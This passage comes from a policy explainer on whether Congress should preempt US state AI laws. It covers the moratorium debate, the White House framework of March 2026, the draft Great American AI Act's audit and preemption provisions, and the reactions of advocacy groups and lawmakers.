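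Congress has, however, overridden state laws before without replacing them with federal rules. LawAI cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while Congress reduced federal control of them, having decided that competition would work better than regulation. But that law covered a few specific matters in one industry, while the moratorium would have covered nearly every law written for AI, on subjects from hiring software to chatbots.

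The January signers anticipated the objection, writing that preemption "is not about leaving AI unregulated" because existing laws and federal agencies would continue to apply. This is a reasonable answer for many harms, since a company that uses AI to defraud customers or discriminate against job applicants can still face a lawsuit under laws that aren't specific to AI. It is weak for the frontier laws, because ordinary fraud or negligence law does not generally require a developer to publish a safety framework or report a near miss. If Congress preempted those duties without replacing them, they would lapse for the length of the pause.

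The pause would be temporary, but Congress might not agree on a framework before it expired. Suspending state laws first would also give the industry less reason to accept federal rules. Events in 2026 support that concern, since the most detailed federal proposal traded new federal duties for preemption.

### The Great American AI Act

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) said that anything like it would be incredibly hard to pass, even with Republicans in control. Four days later, 32 people signed a letter, published by Independent Women (2026), that supported the framework. Many of them had signed in January. Neither CEI nor R Street appears on the published copy.

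Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan favored closer oversight of AI and, according to Bullock, backed the draft after Anthropic announced the unprecedented cyber capabilities of its Mythos model in April. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, with fines of $1 million per violation. Some of the draft's transparency provisions match SB 53's almost word for word.

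In return, the draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, such as training and testing. Laws that apply generally would survive, as would some rules on what happens after deployment.

Readers of the draft disagree about which state laws it would leave in place. The Washington Examiner wrote that it would not override Illinois's SB 315. That is doubtful, because Bullock reports that even commentators who read the clause narrowly think it would preempt the three frontier laws. Bullock expects courts to read it more broadly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the line between development and deployment does not hold in practice, because developers do the core safety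 work, such as fixing a biased model, before release. A state could then keep its rules for an employer using a hiring tool but lose the power to make the developer correct the tool.

Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but would not pass it with such broad preemption. He would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents that replaced only the state laws on the same subjects. That would meet the objection about a gap and give the January signers the single standard they asked for.

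The draft would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, into something close to a regulator, with $100 million a year and the power to license auditors. That would be less welcome to CEI, which had urged Congress in its January 2025 agenda to resist sweeping AI legislation and avoid creating a new AI agency. NetChoice, which had signed the January letter, objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Some supporters of preemption therefore dislike the federal rules that might win it enough Democratic votes.

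Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter", and the heads of two labor unions rejected the draft. Even at TechFreedom, which had called for Colorado's pause, Jung (2026) concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Congress could not preempt state laws without a bipartisan compromise.

Meanwhile, states continued to legislate, though more cautiously. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that lawmakers were returning with narrower bills after governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed broader ones. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and by October New York and Illinois had enacted their frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*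 (2026) reported that at the end of November EPIC was still contesting federal efforts to override such laws and maintained that no president or agency could erase them.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. Supporters will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill after the Congress elected in November takes office in January 2027. The new Congress's position on preemption is not yet known.
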